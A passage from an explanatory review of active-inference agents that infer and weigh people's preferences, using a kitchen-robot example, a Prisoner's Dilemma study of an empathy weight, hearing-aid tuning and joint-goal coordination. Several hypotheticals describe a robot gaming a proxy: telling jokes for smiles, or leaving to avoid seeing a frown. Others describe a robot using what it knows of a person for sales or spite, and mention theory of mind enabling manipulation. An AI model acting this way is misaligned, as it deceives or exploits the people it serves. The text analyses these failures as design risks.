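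The difference is whether the planner picks a drink before or after averaging over the possible answers. After the answer "tea", serving tea is worth −0.3 and serving coffee −2.7, and after "coffee" the values are reversed. A planner that accounts for how the answer will change its belief picks the best drink for each answer and then averages, which gives −0.3. If the planner uses fixed sequences instead, it averages each drink's value before picking the best, which gives −1.5.

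| Robot | Pragmatic value, serving at once | Pragmatic value, asking first | Most it would pay for the answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No tie | 0 | 0 | 0.368 |
| Tie, fixed sequences | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0.368 |
| Tie, foresees its belief, no information term | −1.5 | −0.3 | 1.2 |
| Tie, foresees its belief, with information term | −1.5 | −0.3 | 1.568 |

Until it has an answer, the robot with a tie and fixed sequences behaves just like the robot with no tie. Both ask only for the information gain. If asking carries a penalty of 0.5 nats, for example because the person is on the phone, neither asks. The robot with the tie serves a drink at once and is right half the time, although asking would have left it 0.7 nats better off by its own preferences. If the information gain outweighs the penalty, both robots ask, but they behave differently once they have the answer. The one with the tie replans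 with its new belief and serves the right drink 90% of the time.

*Sophisticated Inference* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2020) introduced a planner that does foresee how its beliefs will change. The paper explains it with a gambling machine that has three arms. One outer arm pays and the other loses, but the player doesn't know which is which and can't switch after choosing an outer arm. The middle arm pays nothing but reveals the winning arm. What the paper calls a "naive" agent pulls the middle arm only because this resolves uncertainty. A "sophisticated" agent works out what it would believe after each possible result, what it would then do, and how good that would be. It pulls the middle arm partly because it expects to win afterwards. Both agents make the same first move, and Friston and colleagues state that this move alone doesn't show that an agent is gathering information for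 the sake of later reward.

The sophisticated score is recursive. The expected free energy of asking is the penalty for the question, minus the information gain, plus the average expected free energy of the best next action. With a penalty of 0.5 nats, that is 0.5 − 0.368 + 0.3 = 0.432, against 1.5 for serving at once, so the robot asks. Pitliya and colleagues' search uses the same recursion, so it could account for the person's reply to a question and the robot's next belief.

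Friston and colleagues say their game confounds agents based on Bayesian decision theory because every sequence of moves has the same expected payoff. That is true of fixed sequences, but not of the plan "look, then choose the winning arm". The maze simulation has the same problem. Sajid and colleagues included a third mouse that maximised expected utility alone, and it was indifferent between reading the cue and waiting in the middle. When it did read the cue, it had only one plausible arm to go to. By their figures, the correct arm has cheese 98% of the time, and the log-preferences are 6 for success and −6 for failure. Reading the cue first is therefore worth 5.76 nats to a mouse that foresees how it will use the cue, even without a term for information gain.

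Results on the Tiger problem support this reading. Cooper and Velasquez gave one agent a score that contained only reward, but let it plan six steps ahead through its own future beliefs. It chose the right door 99.5% of the time, the same as an agent with an information term. A reward-only agent that looked one step ahead did so 84.6% of the time.

*Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) proves results for the simpler case in which the agent can see the state of the world. When preferences are as sharp as possible, the standard scheme is guaranteed to maximise reward only in single-step decisions. That guarantee fails for longer decisions because the scheme adds up the scores of all possible continuations, including those the agent would never choose when the time came. The recursive scheme maximises reward over any finite number of steps. When the state is hidden,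 as z is, Rosas and colleagues note that a similar recursion holds if the planner treats the agent's belief as the state.

The link between the robot's belief about z and its preferences can also be missing from an otherwise sophisticated planner. Suppose the designer computes C from the robot's current belief about z and passes it to the planner as a fixed table. At a belief of 0.5, the average log-preference is −1.5 for both tea and coffee. The planner correctly predicts that an answer would move its belief to 0.9, but it still scores the drinks with the old table, so the 1.2-nat gain from asking disappears again. To include that gain, the planner has to recompute the preferences for each belief it might reach.

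Wei describes a shortcut for planning under uncertainty that has the opposite fault, the QMDP heuristic. It assumes that the agent will know the state completely after its next action, whatever that action is. If asking carries a penalty of 0.1 nats and waiting carries none, a robot using this heuristic waits, because it expects to know what the person wants either way. It learns nothing by waiting, so it makes the same choice at the next step.

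### What has to hold for the knowledge to help

What the robot learns about z will reliably help the person only if C depends on z and favours the person's satisfaction. C must also change whenever new evidence changes the robot's belief about z, and the planner must account for how C would change under beliefs the robot may hold later. If the planner doesn't do this, the robot can still help if it happens to get an answer about z. Failing any of the other conditions affects what the robot does with that answer.

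A designer could easily cut C off from later evidence by reading off the person's preference once and storing the result. Suppose the robot is 90% sure on the first day that the person wants tea, and C is fixed to favour tea from then on. If the person's wish has a 10% chance of switching each morning, the probability that tea is still right falls to 63% after five mornings and approaches 50% after that. The robot may ask each morning to reduce its uncertainty, and update its belief about z with every change, but still serve tea because C is fixed.

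Letting C change with experience doesn't solve this by itself, because the agent may learn from its own experience rather than the person's. In *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*, Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021) built an agent called Pepper that starts without preferences and learns them. After each episode, Pepper adds what it has encountered to a running count, and the counts become its preference distribution. Pepper became confident in its preferences and acted on them in a stable environment, but stayed uncertain and kept exploring in a changing one. If a kitchen robot learned this way, starting with one imaginary serving of each drink, and happened to serve tea eight times and coffee twice, its preference distribution would give serving tea a probability of 0.75, regardless of what the person said or drank. The paper notes that preferences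 acquired this way can conflict with objective goals, and gives kleptomania as an example.

An agent with its own goals can also have good reason to learn what a person wants without valuing their satisfaction. Suppose the robot's C favours selling the person a subscription by 3 nats. A sales pitch built around the drink they like works 60% of the time, and one built around the other drink works 20% of the time. If the robot picks a pitch at random, it makes a sale 40% of the time. Asking first raises this to 56%, so the answer is worth 0.48 nats. The robot now has a practical reason to ask, as well as curiosity, and that reason doesn't depend on whether the subscription benefits the person.

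Street (2024), in *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment*, describes helpful and harmful uses of this knowledge in language models. A model that can tell what a user means by "help me file my tax return" can find them an adviser, complete the form or explain the rules, depending on what they want. The same ability could help an advertiser or a political campaign create desires that don't serve the user. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) likewise argues that theory of mind makes an AI system better able to act on people's values but is also required for manipulation and deception. It adds that a system that cared about people's preferences for their own sake would also need preferences about those preferences.

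Published models also tend to stop at prediction. Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, observe that earlier active-inference models predict what another agent will do without giving that agent's outcomes any value. In their simulations, better prediction alone didn't produce cooperation. An agent that only predicts others can still look considerate. For example, the agent of Pitliya and colleagues left an apple to its rival because it had better prospects elsewhere.

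Even a tie that satisfies all the conditions does no more than get the person what they want. Street points out that some users want to harm someone, and that a system should sometimes refuse to help with a goal it has understood perfectly. For the agent to refuse in such cases, the designer needs to put something in C besides the tie.

The sign of the tie is the hardest thing to judge from the robot's behaviour. Suppose the robot has a 3-nat preference for the person being dissatisfied. If it serves at once, it has an even chance of dissatisfying the person, for a pragmatic value of −1.5. If it asks first, it can serve the drink the person didn't name and succeed 90% of the time, for −0.3. The answer is again worth 1.2 nats, and the information gain is again 0.368. Albarracin and colleagues represent this kind of spite with a negative weight on the other agent's outcomes. The spiteful robot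 asks the same question as the helpful one, will give up as much for the answer, and draws the same conclusion from it, so the person can't tell them apart until the drink arrives.

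## Giving weight to the other person's expected outcomes

The most direct way to give the robot a reason to serve the right drink is to count the person's score as part of its own. The robot computes one expected free energy from its own preferences and another from the person's, then ranks its actions by a weighted average of the two:

G_social(a) = (1 − λ) G_self(a) + λ G_other(a)

The other-regarding weight, λ, runs from 0 to 1. At 0 the robot considers only its own preferences, and at 1 only the person's. Albarracin and colleagues call λ an empathy parameter. Psychologists use "empathy" for several abilities, including working out what someone thinks and sharing what they feel, but λ stands for concern, the wish for the other person to do well.

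### How the weight changes a choice

Suppose coffee is less trouble to make, so the robot's own C favours coffee by 1 nat. As before, someone who wants tea has a preference distribution of 0.8 for tea and 0.2 for coffee, a difference of 1.386 nats. A robot that is certain they want tea will make it if 1.386λ is greater than 1 − λ, so λ must exceed 0.42. If the robot is 90% sure, the expected difference shrinks to 1.109 nats, and λ must exceed 0.47. If it is 50% sure, the two drinks are equally good for the person on average, so the robot makes coffee at any λ below 1.

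The robot's belief about z now affects which drink scores best, because C_z appears in the score as well as in the likelihood. How much effort the robot will make for someone depends on how sure it is of what they want.

"Expected outcomes" is ambiguous when the robot and the person believe different things. In the earlier example of the two tins, suppose the contents were swapped while the person was out of the room. If the robot computes G_other from the person's beliefs, it will rate the left tin as the best one to hand a tea lover, even though that tin now holds coffee. If it combines the person's preferences with its own knowledge, it will rate the right tin as best. The robot needs the person's beliefs to predict what they will do, but it needs its own beliefs to work out how to help them.

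### Robots that give way

In *Active Inference With Empathy Mechanism for Socially Behaved Artificial Agents in Diverse Situations*, Matsumura, Esaki and colleagues (2024) tried the idea on robots moving through a shared space. The empathic robot reuses its own model to simulate the other's perspective, and can choose a movement that lowers the other's expected free energy. With two agents, it shortened the other's journey by 13.7% and widened the gap between them by 25.8%, while its own journey grew by 8.2%. If the two journeys were about equally long, the pair travelled nearly 3% less in total.

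The agent also behaved more socially when the others around it were altruistic, and less so when they were selfish. This response seems sensible, but navigation is a weak test of whether an agent gives weight to others' outcomes, because a collision is bad for both robots and the one that yields loses a few metres at most. Albarracin and colleagues point out that the navigation study did not examine repeated games, in which one side can repeatedly profit from the other's goodwill.

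### A game in which concern is costly

Albarracin and colleagues therefore chose the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players decide at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. A player who cares only about points does better by defecting, whatever the other player does.

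The agents' models contain preference distributions, but the agents do not use them to make the choice. Instead, they use the negative expected payoffs from the table above in place of G_self and G_other. Unlike a full expected free energy, these values leave out anything the partner might learn.

With payoffs this simple, the effect of λ can be worked out by hand. Let q be the probability, in the agent's view, that its partner will cooperate. Cooperating instead of defecting costs the agent 2 points if the partner cooperates (3 instead of 5) and 1 point if the partner defects (0 instead of 1), so the average cost is 1 + q. It gives the partner 3 extra points if the partner cooperates and 4 if the partner defects, an average of 4 − q. The weighted advantage of cooperating is

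λ(4 − q) − (1 − λ)(1 + q) = 5λ − 1 − q

An agent that is certain its partner will cooperate needs a λ above 0.4 to cooperate. If it is certain its partner will defect, it only needs a λ above 0.2, because it gives up less by cooperating and its partner gains more. At λ = 0.3, the agent therefore does best by its own score if it cooperates with defectors and defects against cooperators, which is the opposite of reciprocity.

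### What the agent infers about its partner

The agent estimates q with a particle filter, a method that keeps many complete guesses about something hidden and reweights them as evidence arrives. Each guess, or particle, is a profile of the partner with four numbers in it, and it predicts the partner's next move:

P(partner cooperates) = σ(β(α + ρf + 5λ_j − p − 1))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The cooperation bias α is a general tendency to cooperate. Reciprocity, ρ, measures how strongly the partner responds to the agent's earlier move, with f equal to +1 if the agent cooperated and −1 if it defected. The partner's precision is β, and its concern for the agent is λ_j. The last three terms are the advantage worked out above, but from the partner's side, where p is the partner's estimate of the probability that the agent will cooperate.

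For example, two particles might start with equal weight, both with α = 0, ρ = 0 and β = 1, when p is 0.5. The particle with λ_j = 0 predicts cooperation with probability 0.18, and the caring one, with λ_j = 0.6, predicts it with probability 0.82. After the partner cooperates once, the caring particle has 82% of the weight, and after a second time it has 95%. While the particles still disagree, the agent relies on a default forecast calculated from the partner's payoffs, and it shifts to the filter's forecast as they converge.

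The filter has trouble separating concern from habit. The formula adds α and 5λ_j, so a partner with α = 3 and no concern would cooperate exactly as often as one with α = 0 and λ_j = 0.6, after any history. However long the game lasts, the agent cannot distinguish the two from the partner's moves, only from its own starting assumptions. There are signs of this in the simulations, where the estimate of α became strongly positive when the partner's λ was 0.7, although the partner was cooperating out of concern and its decision rule contained no habitual bias.

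When the filter is running, the agent's score also includes the expected information gain about λ_j alone. The agent therefore has some reason to choose a move that will make the partner's reply reveal more about λ_j. One point of payoff counts as much as one nat of information gain.

#### The partner's payoffs are given

Albarracin and colleagues describe agents that treat others' preferences as hidden variables. In the simulations, however, the agent infers only how its partner behaves and how much its partner cares. It takes the value of each outcome to the partner directly from the payoff table. No agent has to infer whether its partner prefers 5 points to 3, so the experiment tests the weight λ but not the preference state z that λ would multiply.

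Inferring the payoffs from behaviour would be harder than inferring which drink someone likes, because the weighted average depends on how much they like it. Someone with a log-preference difference of 1.386 and β = 1 chooses tea as often as someone with a difference of 0.693 and β = 2. A robot with λ = 0.5 that finds coffee 1 nat less trouble has to tell these two people apart to apply its rule correctly. It should make tea for the first, whose threshold for λ is 0.42, and coffee for the second, whose threshold is 0.59.

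In *Combining Theory of Mind and Kindness for Self-Supervised Human-AI Alignment*, Hewson (2024) avoids the problem by assuming that other people's rewards resemble the model's own. A model that prefers coffee would then have to learn from scratch that anyone prefers tea. Until it did, giving more weight to other people would lead it to serve more coffee.

### Cooperation with and without concern

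The main comparison separates predicting the partner from caring about it. Each pair of identical agents played 25 runs of 100 rounds, choosing one round at a time.

| Both agents | Both cooperate | Both defect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| λ = 0, no learning about the partner | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| λ = 0, learning | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| λ = 0.6, learning | 0.95 | 0.00 |

Learning about the partner produced no mutual cooperation when λ was 0, but with the same learning and a λ of 0.6, both agents cooperated in 95% of rounds. Albarracin and colleagues take this as evidence that prediction and concern are separate parts of the design. They expect the same pattern in any architecture that separates them, whether or not it uses free energy. The more modest advantage they claim for active inference is that it expresses concern, self-interest and curiosity in the same unit.

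The result follows from the payoffs. The advantage of cooperating is −1 − q at λ = 0, which is always negative, and 2 − q at λ = 0.6, which is always positive. An agent with that much concern cooperates without needing to know anything about its partner. In a separate series of runs at λ = 0.5, the rate of mutual cooperation was 0.829 both with and without learning. Concern is enough without inference here because cooperating is the only way to be kind in this game. In the kitchen, the robot has to choose between two drinks, and even with λ = 1 it chooses the wrong one half the time if it doesn't know what the person wants.

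#### What learning adds in the middle range

Learning made more difference when the agent's concern for its partner (λ) was moderate. With the partner's λ fixed at 0.7, learning raised mutual cooperation from 46.9% to 52.8% when the agent's λ was 0.4, but only from 1.8% to 2.2% when it was 0.2. Albarracin and colleagues explain that recognising a cooperative partner makes cooperation easier near the threshold.

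Their own scoring rule makes that explanation doubtful. The advantage of cooperating is 5λ − 1 − q, so it falls as q, the agent's confidence that its partner will cooperate, rises. At λ = 0.4 the advantage drops to zero when q reaches 1, leaving the agent equally likely to cooperate or defect. Both reported figures are close to 50%. Better recognition of a cooperative partner would bring the agent closer to that even split, but it can't account for a rise to 52.8%.

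The information term might explain the difference between the agents that learned and those that didn't, because only the agents that learned had it. Albarracin and colleagues acknowledge that isolating its effect would take a separate test, which they have not run. A single move with two possible values carries at most 0.693 nats of information, so the term can't reverse a preference worth more than 0.693 points. At λ = 0 and λ = 0.6 the preference is always worth at least 1 point, so the table above would look much the same without the information term. This bound doesn't rule out the term as a cause of the gain at λ = 0.4.

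Pairs in which both agents had a λ of 0.3 gained far more from learning, with mutual cooperation rising from 1.5% to 19.5%. Oddly, the formula suggests that they cooperated more because each agent learned that the other often defected. Without learning, each expected the other to cooperate with a probability of at least 0.88, and at that probability defecting scores better. Expecting less cooperation made cooperating more worthwhile.

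Opposite forecasts probably also explain why the results of two of the paper's analyses differ. Both analyses pair an agent at λ = 0.2 with a partner at 0.7 and switch learning off, but one reports mutual cooperation in 49% of rounds and the other in 1.8%. At a precision of 4, which the paper uses in several runs, the formula gives 50% for an agent certain its partner will defect and 1.8% for one certain its partner will cooperate.

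#### Cooperating for other reasons

An agent can also cooperate because it benefits from doing so. Albarracin and colleagues paired an agent whose λ was 0.3 with tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies the other player's last move. The agent cooperated 47% of the time when it looked one round ahead and 95% of the time when it looked two rounds ahead, and its average payoff rose from 2.37 to 2.93. At this λ, cooperating now lowers the weighted score by at most half a point, and the partner's cooperation in the next round raises it by at least 1.5.

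Planning further ahead slightly reduced cooperation when the partner had the same λ as the agent but looked only one round ahead, because such a partner hardly responds to the agent's actions. At λ = 0.4, planning three rounds ahead instead of one lowered the rate of mutual cooperation from 0.529 to 0.461. So an observer can't infer much about an agent's concern for its partner from a rise or fall in cooperation without knowing what the agent expects in return.

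Spite is equally hard to detect in this game. Pairs of agents that gave each other's payoffs a negative weight defected together in every round, and pairs that gave them no weight did so in 99.9% of rounds. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting raises an agent's own payoff and lowers its partner's, so both kinds of agent have reason to defect. They would behave very differently if harming the partner lowered their own payoff.

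When an agent in a high-λ pair defects by chance, the pair soon returns to mutual cooperation. At λ = 0.7, cooperating is better by at least 1.5 points whatever the partner has just done, so a defection gives the agent no reason to stop cooperating. Albarracin and colleagues compare this pattern to apology and forgiveness, which goes further than the scoring rule supports.

### Exploitation or service?

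That same steadiness leaves the agent open to exploitation. Albarracin and colleagues matched an agent that had λ = 0.6 against one that always defects, for 100 rounds and with 10 random seeds. The concerned agent predicted the defections accurately but still earned 0 points a round, while its partner earned 5. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, was 0.001, whereas always forecasting 50% would score 0.25.

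The agent cooperated in at least 97% of rounds against every fixed strategy it met. Forecasting defection raises the advantage of cooperating over defecting from 1 point to 2. The agent also does not count cooperating with a defector as a loss. At λ = 0.6, a round in which it gets 0 and its partner gets 5 has a weighted value of 0.6 × 5 = 3, the same as mutual cooperation. With any higher λ, it would prefer to be the only one cooperating.

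Albarracin and colleagues treat this as a weakness of fixed concern. It clearly is one between equals, but less obviously so for an assistant. A kitchen robot that makes tea all day for someone who never does anything for it is doing its job, and a payoff record of 0 to 5 describes that day quite well. Calling this exploitation assumes that the robot's own payoff matters, either to the robot or to somebody else.

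The robot's loss often matters to somebody else. Its own preferences may include keeping enough charge to bring another resident their evening medicine. Suppose that preference is worth 2 nats, and making one more cup of tea would flatten the battery. The tea is worth 1.386 nats to the person asking, so the robot makes it at any λ above 0.59. The agent in the simulations would make the tea. The other resident would then miss their medicine, but the calculation counts this as a loss to the robot.

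The same danger appears when several people share the robot. For a group of N agents, Albarracin and colleagues suggest dividing λ equally, giving each of the others λ/(N − 1). They have not tested this. Equal shares don't give people equal influence, because whoever has the strongest preferences moves the total most. If two people prefer tea by 1.386 nats each and a third prefers coffee by 3, everyone gets coffee. Anyone who convinces the robot that they feel twice as strongly as they do doubles their weight, and the robot can't easily check, since plain choices don't reveal intensity. An assistant is therefore more exposed to people who overstate how strongly they want something than to people who give nothing back.

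The right λ also depends on who the other party is. If the robot orders groceries from a shop's sales agent, a λ of 0.6 towards that agent means accepting its prices at the household's expense. Even a designer who is happy for the robot to serve its owner at a loss to itself will want a much lower λ for everyone it bargains with.

The reverse pairing is the dangerous one for the person. When an agent that could predict its partner but gave no weight to the partner's outcomes met an agent with λ = 0.6, the first gained 4.99 points a round over the second. People who trust an assistant that predicts them well but gives their interests no weight are in the second agent's position.

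### Where the weight should come from

In every run of the game, λ stayed at the value the experimenters had chosen. Other proposals also leave an agent's concern for others to its designer. Hewson would give a model a single objective, kindness, which he defines as maximising the expected future rewards of every individual the model knows of. He offers this as an example and thinks society should choose the objective democratically. In *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*, Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025) take "boundless care" for all beings from Buddhist ethics, want designers to build it into an AI system's model of the world, and suggest active inference as a suitable framework for later systems. However, they only tested prompts asking GPT-4o, a language model, to reflect on that principle and three others. The prompts changed the model's answers and improved its performance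 on a safety benchmark, but this isn't evidence of how a built-in weight would behave.

A designer who sets λ can at least state it and keep it constant. But the agent then shows the same concern for a grateful partner, a cheat and a sales agent, as described above.

#### Adjusting concern to the partner

Albarracin and colleagues think the natural next step is to let the agent's λ depend on the λ it infers in its partner. The simplest rule would be to match it. Against a constant defector, the agent's estimate of λ_j should fall, the agent would lower its own λ to match, and both players would end up with 1 point a round. Two agents that both started with a high λ could keep it. Albarracin and colleagues haven't built this, though they say they are working on a version in which λ depends on the agent's own resources.

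Matching would depend on estimating how much the partner cares about the agent's outcomes, which is the estimate the particle filter is least able to make. A partner who cooperates out of habit, or while waiting for a better moment to defect, looks the same as one who cares.

They also sketch a version in which the agent's concern for its partner depends on how well it predicts. The agent would give more precision to the partner's perspective when modelling the partner reliably improves its forecasts, and less when the social environment turns hostile, falling back on its own point of view. But the constant defector is about as hostile as a partner can be in this game, and the agent predicted it almost perfectly, so if concern depends on prediction quality, concern for the defector should go up.

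Reciprocity may be the wrong test for an assistant. Someone who is ill, confused or rude gives little back, and a robot that cared about people only as much as they cared about it would help them least. Adjusting λ for reciprocity makes more sense between agents that represent different owners.

Albarracin and colleagues raise a more basic objection to their own proposal, which is that adjusting precision is "motivationally neutral". It determines when modelling another agent is useful, but not whether an agent will use the model to cooperate or to exploit. A con artist, for example, also pays closer attention to people who are easy to read, but does so to exploit them.

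They mention two slower ways concern could arise. An agent might learn its λ over a long history of interactions, or λ might be a trait that evolves over generations, with payoffs determining which agents leave copies. In this game, evolution would work against concern if agents met at random. In a population with a share x of concerned agents, a concerned agent earns about 3x a round and a selfish one about 1 + 4x, which is more at every value of x. Concern could spread only if concerned agents met each other more often than they would by chance, or if something outside the game, such as reputation, changed the payoffs.

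#### Growing concern from the agent's own needs

Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) doubt that an agent can care about anyone unless it has something at stake itself. They argue that current work on artificial empathy encourages sociopathic behaviour because it focuses on understanding and performance and leaves out feeling. They want "artificially vulnerable" machines that can be harmed. Albarracin and colleagues cite this work alongside that of Safron and colleagues, who describe how an agent that models itself and the world could acquire a lasting concern for others without having it specified in advance. Albarracin and colleagues agree that their own model can show what concern does but not where it comes from.

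The best evidence for this view comes from *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024; Man also co-authored Christov-Moore's paper). Yoshida and Man used reinforcement learning to train agents to learn from reward, and gave each agent an internal state that it had to keep within healthy limits. Agents in one condition could observe a partner's internal state, while in the other the partner's state directly affected their own, so a partner's distress could reduce their well-being. Across three simple environments, agents helped each other only in the second condition.

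This is evidence from outside active inference for the distinction between knowing about a need and having a reason to meet it. It is weaker evidence that concern can grow out of an agent's needs. The needs gave the agents something to lose, but Yoshida and Man built the coupling that connected one agent's loss to another's. The strength of that coupling has much the same effect as λ.

A further problem with concern that works through the agent's own distress is that the agent can reduce the distress without helping. A commenter on the LessWrong post *empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* considers why people might stop cringing after watching others get punched day after day. The commenter suspects that they mostly learn to turn their attention elsewhere because the reaction is unpleasant.

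The kitchen robot could do the same. Suppose it is penalized 3 nats whenever it sees a disappointed face, and it serves a drink without asking. Its expected penalty is 1.5 nats if it stays to watch and zero if it leaves before the first sip. A robot that scores the person's outcome directly gains nothing by leaving, because the person is just as likely to have the wrong drink whether or not the robot stays.

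Albarracin and colleagues suggest giving agents something like social urges, such as a need for affiliation, whose satisfaction depends on how well their partners are doing. Whether this works depends on how the designer links the need to the partner's welfare. A robot can detect company and approval much more easily than welfare, and a robot that needed company might keep someone talking in the kitchen long after they wanted to take their tea and go.

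## Making the inferred preferences the agent's own

A robot that weighs the person's score against its own needs the number λ to settle every conflict between them. It can do without that number if it has a single score and the person's wishes are already in it. The designer leaves a gap in C, and the robot fills the gap with what it infers about z. If the person seems to want tea, then the person having tea becomes one of the robot's own preferred outcomes. (The problem of weighting comes back if C also contains other preferences, since somebody still has to decide how strong each of them is.)

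Researchers have tied the agent's preferences to the person's inferred preferences in three ways. In some systems, one module infers z and passes its current belief to another module that plans. In others, the agent always prefers signs that the person is satisfied and has to find out what produces them. In a third kind, two partners infer a single goal for the pair and act on it together.

### Passing the current belief to the planner

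Suppose one module observes the person and estimates a 90% probability that they want tea. It sends that probability to a second module, which builds C from it, plans the robot's movements, and rebuilds C whenever a new estimate arrives. A designer can test or replace either module separately, and the second module needs no theory of mind.

A copied preference has to specify whose outcome it concerns. If a robot literally copied a tea lover's preference for having tea, it would prefer to have tea itself and would compete with the person for the last tea bag. The preferred outcome in the robot's C has to be "the person has tea".

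The planner also needs a rule for turning an uncertain belief into one preference distribution, and the obvious rules can lead to different actions. Suppose a robot can serve a visitor a nut biscuit or a plain one. It thinks there is a 90% chance that the visitor likes both equally and a 10% chance that they are allergic, in which case their preference distribution gives the nut biscuit a probability of only 0.001. Mixing the two possible distributions in proportion to the robot's belief favours the plain biscuit by 0.20 nats, while averaging the log-preferences with the same weights favours it by 0.69 nats. If the robot also had its own preference of 0.5 nats for serving the nut biscuit, because the packet is already open, it would serve it under the first rule but not under the second. Raising the allergic visitor's probability for the nut biscuit from 0.001 to 0.1 would reduce the plain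 biscuit's lead only slightly under the first rule, but greatly under the second.

Wen (2025), in *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference*, proposes passing preferences down a hierarchy of agents in ordinary language. Statements of value would replace the numbers in C, each agent would receive its preferences from the one above, and human values would form the outermost layer. People could then read what each agent is trying to do and correct it. But the statements would have to include any doubt about what people value, or the agents lower down would act on a guess as if it were an instruction.

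An assistant's C shouldn't be a complete copy of its user's, so inferring z fills in only part of the assistant's C. Murray-Smith and colleagues argue that the two sets of preferences should be aligned but need not mirror each other. A teaching program has to value practice that the learner dislikes now but benefits from later, and a car has to stay stable and behave courteously on the road.

Passing on the current belief has the same drawback as the fixed table described earlier, because the planner assigns no value to a question that might change C. A designer can work around this by having the module that infers z ask the questions.

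### Preferring signs of satisfaction

C can also stay fixed. Suppose the robot prefers a smile to a frown by 3 nats, whoever it is serving. The person's preference then enters through the likelihood A, because tea makes a tea lover smile and a coffee lover frown. No module has to rebuild C after the person answers a question, so a planner that predicts its own later beliefs needs no extra mechanism to account for the benefit of asking.

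But smiles have other causes, such as politeness. Suppose the person smiles 90% of the time at the right drink and, to be polite, 30% of the time at the wrong one. The robot gets a smile 60% of the time if it serves at once, and 84% of the time if it first asks a question that the person answers correctly 90% of the time. Asking is now worth 0.72 nats, compared with 1.2 nats when the robot's preference was about the drink itself. If the person is so polite that they smile equally often at either drink, asking is worth nothing to the robot, even though the person would still much rather have the right one.

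Suppose the robot also discovers that a joke gets a smile 95% of the time, whatever is in the cup. Telling the joke and serving at random has a pragmatic value of −0.15, while asking and then serving the drink the person names has a value of −0.48, so the robot tells the joke and stops asking. This is the same problem as the photograph of the cup. A preference for the hidden state "the person is satisfied" helps only if the robot's model distinguishes a smile at the tea from a smile at the joke.

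Designers of hearing aids have good reason to accept this risk, because wearers can't easily describe the sound they want. Ten tuning parameters with five sensible values each give about 10 million possible settings. *A Probabilistic Modeling Approach to Hearing Loss Compensation* (2016) describes an agent that tries a new setting whenever the wearer expresses dissatisfaction and stores each setting the wearer approves as an example of what they like. In *AIDA* (2021), Podusenko, van Erp and colleagues turned this idea into an active-inference agent. The wearer can tap a watch or make a small gesture to show displeasure, for instance when restaurant noise drowns out a friend's voice. The agent then chooses a new setting by expected free energy, balancing what it would learn about the wearer's preferences against what it already knows. It also tracks the acoustic surroundings, because the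 same person may want different settings in a restaurant and on the street.

Podusenko and colleagues define the goal as expecting fewer negative appraisals than the agent would get by leaving the settings alone. In the use they envisage, contented wearers give no appraisal and most wearers respond only occasionally, so the agent has to infer from silence how likely it is that the wearer is content. Suppose a new setting has an even chance of suiting the wearer, who never responds if it does. If a dissatisfied wearer responds only 20% of the time, silence should raise the probability that the setting suits them from 0.5 to 0.56. An agent that assumed dissatisfied wearers respond 90% of the time would raise it to 0.91, and might keep a setting that the wearer was only tolerating.

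Anything that discourages complaints also brings this kind of agent closer to its goal. Podusenko and colleagues want the gesture to be discreet partly because wearers may not want others to notice them adjusting a hearing aid in a business meeting. If a wearer didn't dare tap in meetings, every setting the agent tried there would look like a success. In its formulation, *A Probabilistic Generative Model for Spectral Speech Enhancement* (2026) separates the wearer's true preferences, which it treats as unobserved, from the appraisals, which it treats as evidence about them. It carries the remaining uncertainty through to the sound the hearing aid produces.

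### Inferring one goal for both partners

Some tasks need both parties to act. A robot and a person carrying a table together have to put it down in the same place, so where the person wants it affects whether the robot can succeed.

Maisto, Donnarumma and Pezzulo (2022), in *Interactive inference*, modelled such a task with two simulated agents in a maze of 21 locations. The agents start at opposite ends, with a red button and a blue button on either side of the centre, and must both reach the same button. Each agent infers its own position, its partner's position and the joint goal, which can be both red, both blue or either of the two mixed combinations. The model therefore has no separate variable for what the partner wants. If the partner moves towards red, the agent infers that "both red" is more probable and has more reason to go there itself.

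The preference distribution stays the same throughout. Each agent prefers winning to losing, and if neither knows the goal in advance, meeting at either button counts as a win.

In one simulation, both agents began by treating "both red" and "both blue" as equally likely, so they had no basis for choosing and often failed in the first few trials. Over 100 runs, the pairs settled on a colour well within 15 trials and then almost always succeeded. Maisto and colleagues also ran a version in which the partner's position carried no information about the goal. The agents still learned at the end of each trial whether they had won, but their performance fell drastically and they kept switching between colours. Most of the success in this model therefore came from inferring the goal from the partner's movements.

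The agents carried their beliefs from one trial to the next, but never with a probability above 0.7 for either colour. Evidence favouring the other colour by more than 7 to 3 could therefore reverse the belief. When the experimenters switched one agent's goal partway through, the pair usually needed one or a few trials to agree again. By then, each agent was confident enough to go to its own button instead of following the other.

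#### Making one's own intentions easy to read

In a second simulation, one agent, the leader, knew that the goal was red. The direct route takes three moves, but it leads through the centre and doesn't reveal which button the leader is heading for until the last move. The route round the edge takes five moves and reveals the button early. Leaders mostly took the longer route during the first five trials, and from about the tenth trial they were more likely to take the direct one. When Maisto and colleagues removed the epistemic term from the score, the leaders signalled much less and the pairs took longer to coordinate. People behaved similarly in an earlier experiment with the same maze. They were likely to take the direct route only when their partner had very little uncertainty left.

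This behaviour is useful in an assistant because a robot that reaches clearly for the teapot gives the person time to object before it has made the wrong drink. The leader behaves this way without any preference for being helpful, because the joint goal is one of its own hidden states. It knows its own half (red) and starts with even odds on its partner's half, so it has 0.693 nats of uncertainty about the goal. Maisto and colleagues treat that figure as the leader's estimate of the follower's uncertainty. The leader does not separately represent the follower's beliefs, so the estimate may be poor if the two partners understand the task differently.

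#### Agreement on the wrong goal

Two agents that start undecided score a meeting at red as highly as a meeting at blue, so nothing in C favours the button the partner would prefer. An agent goes to its partner's button because that is the way to win, and it would do equally well if the partner came to its own.

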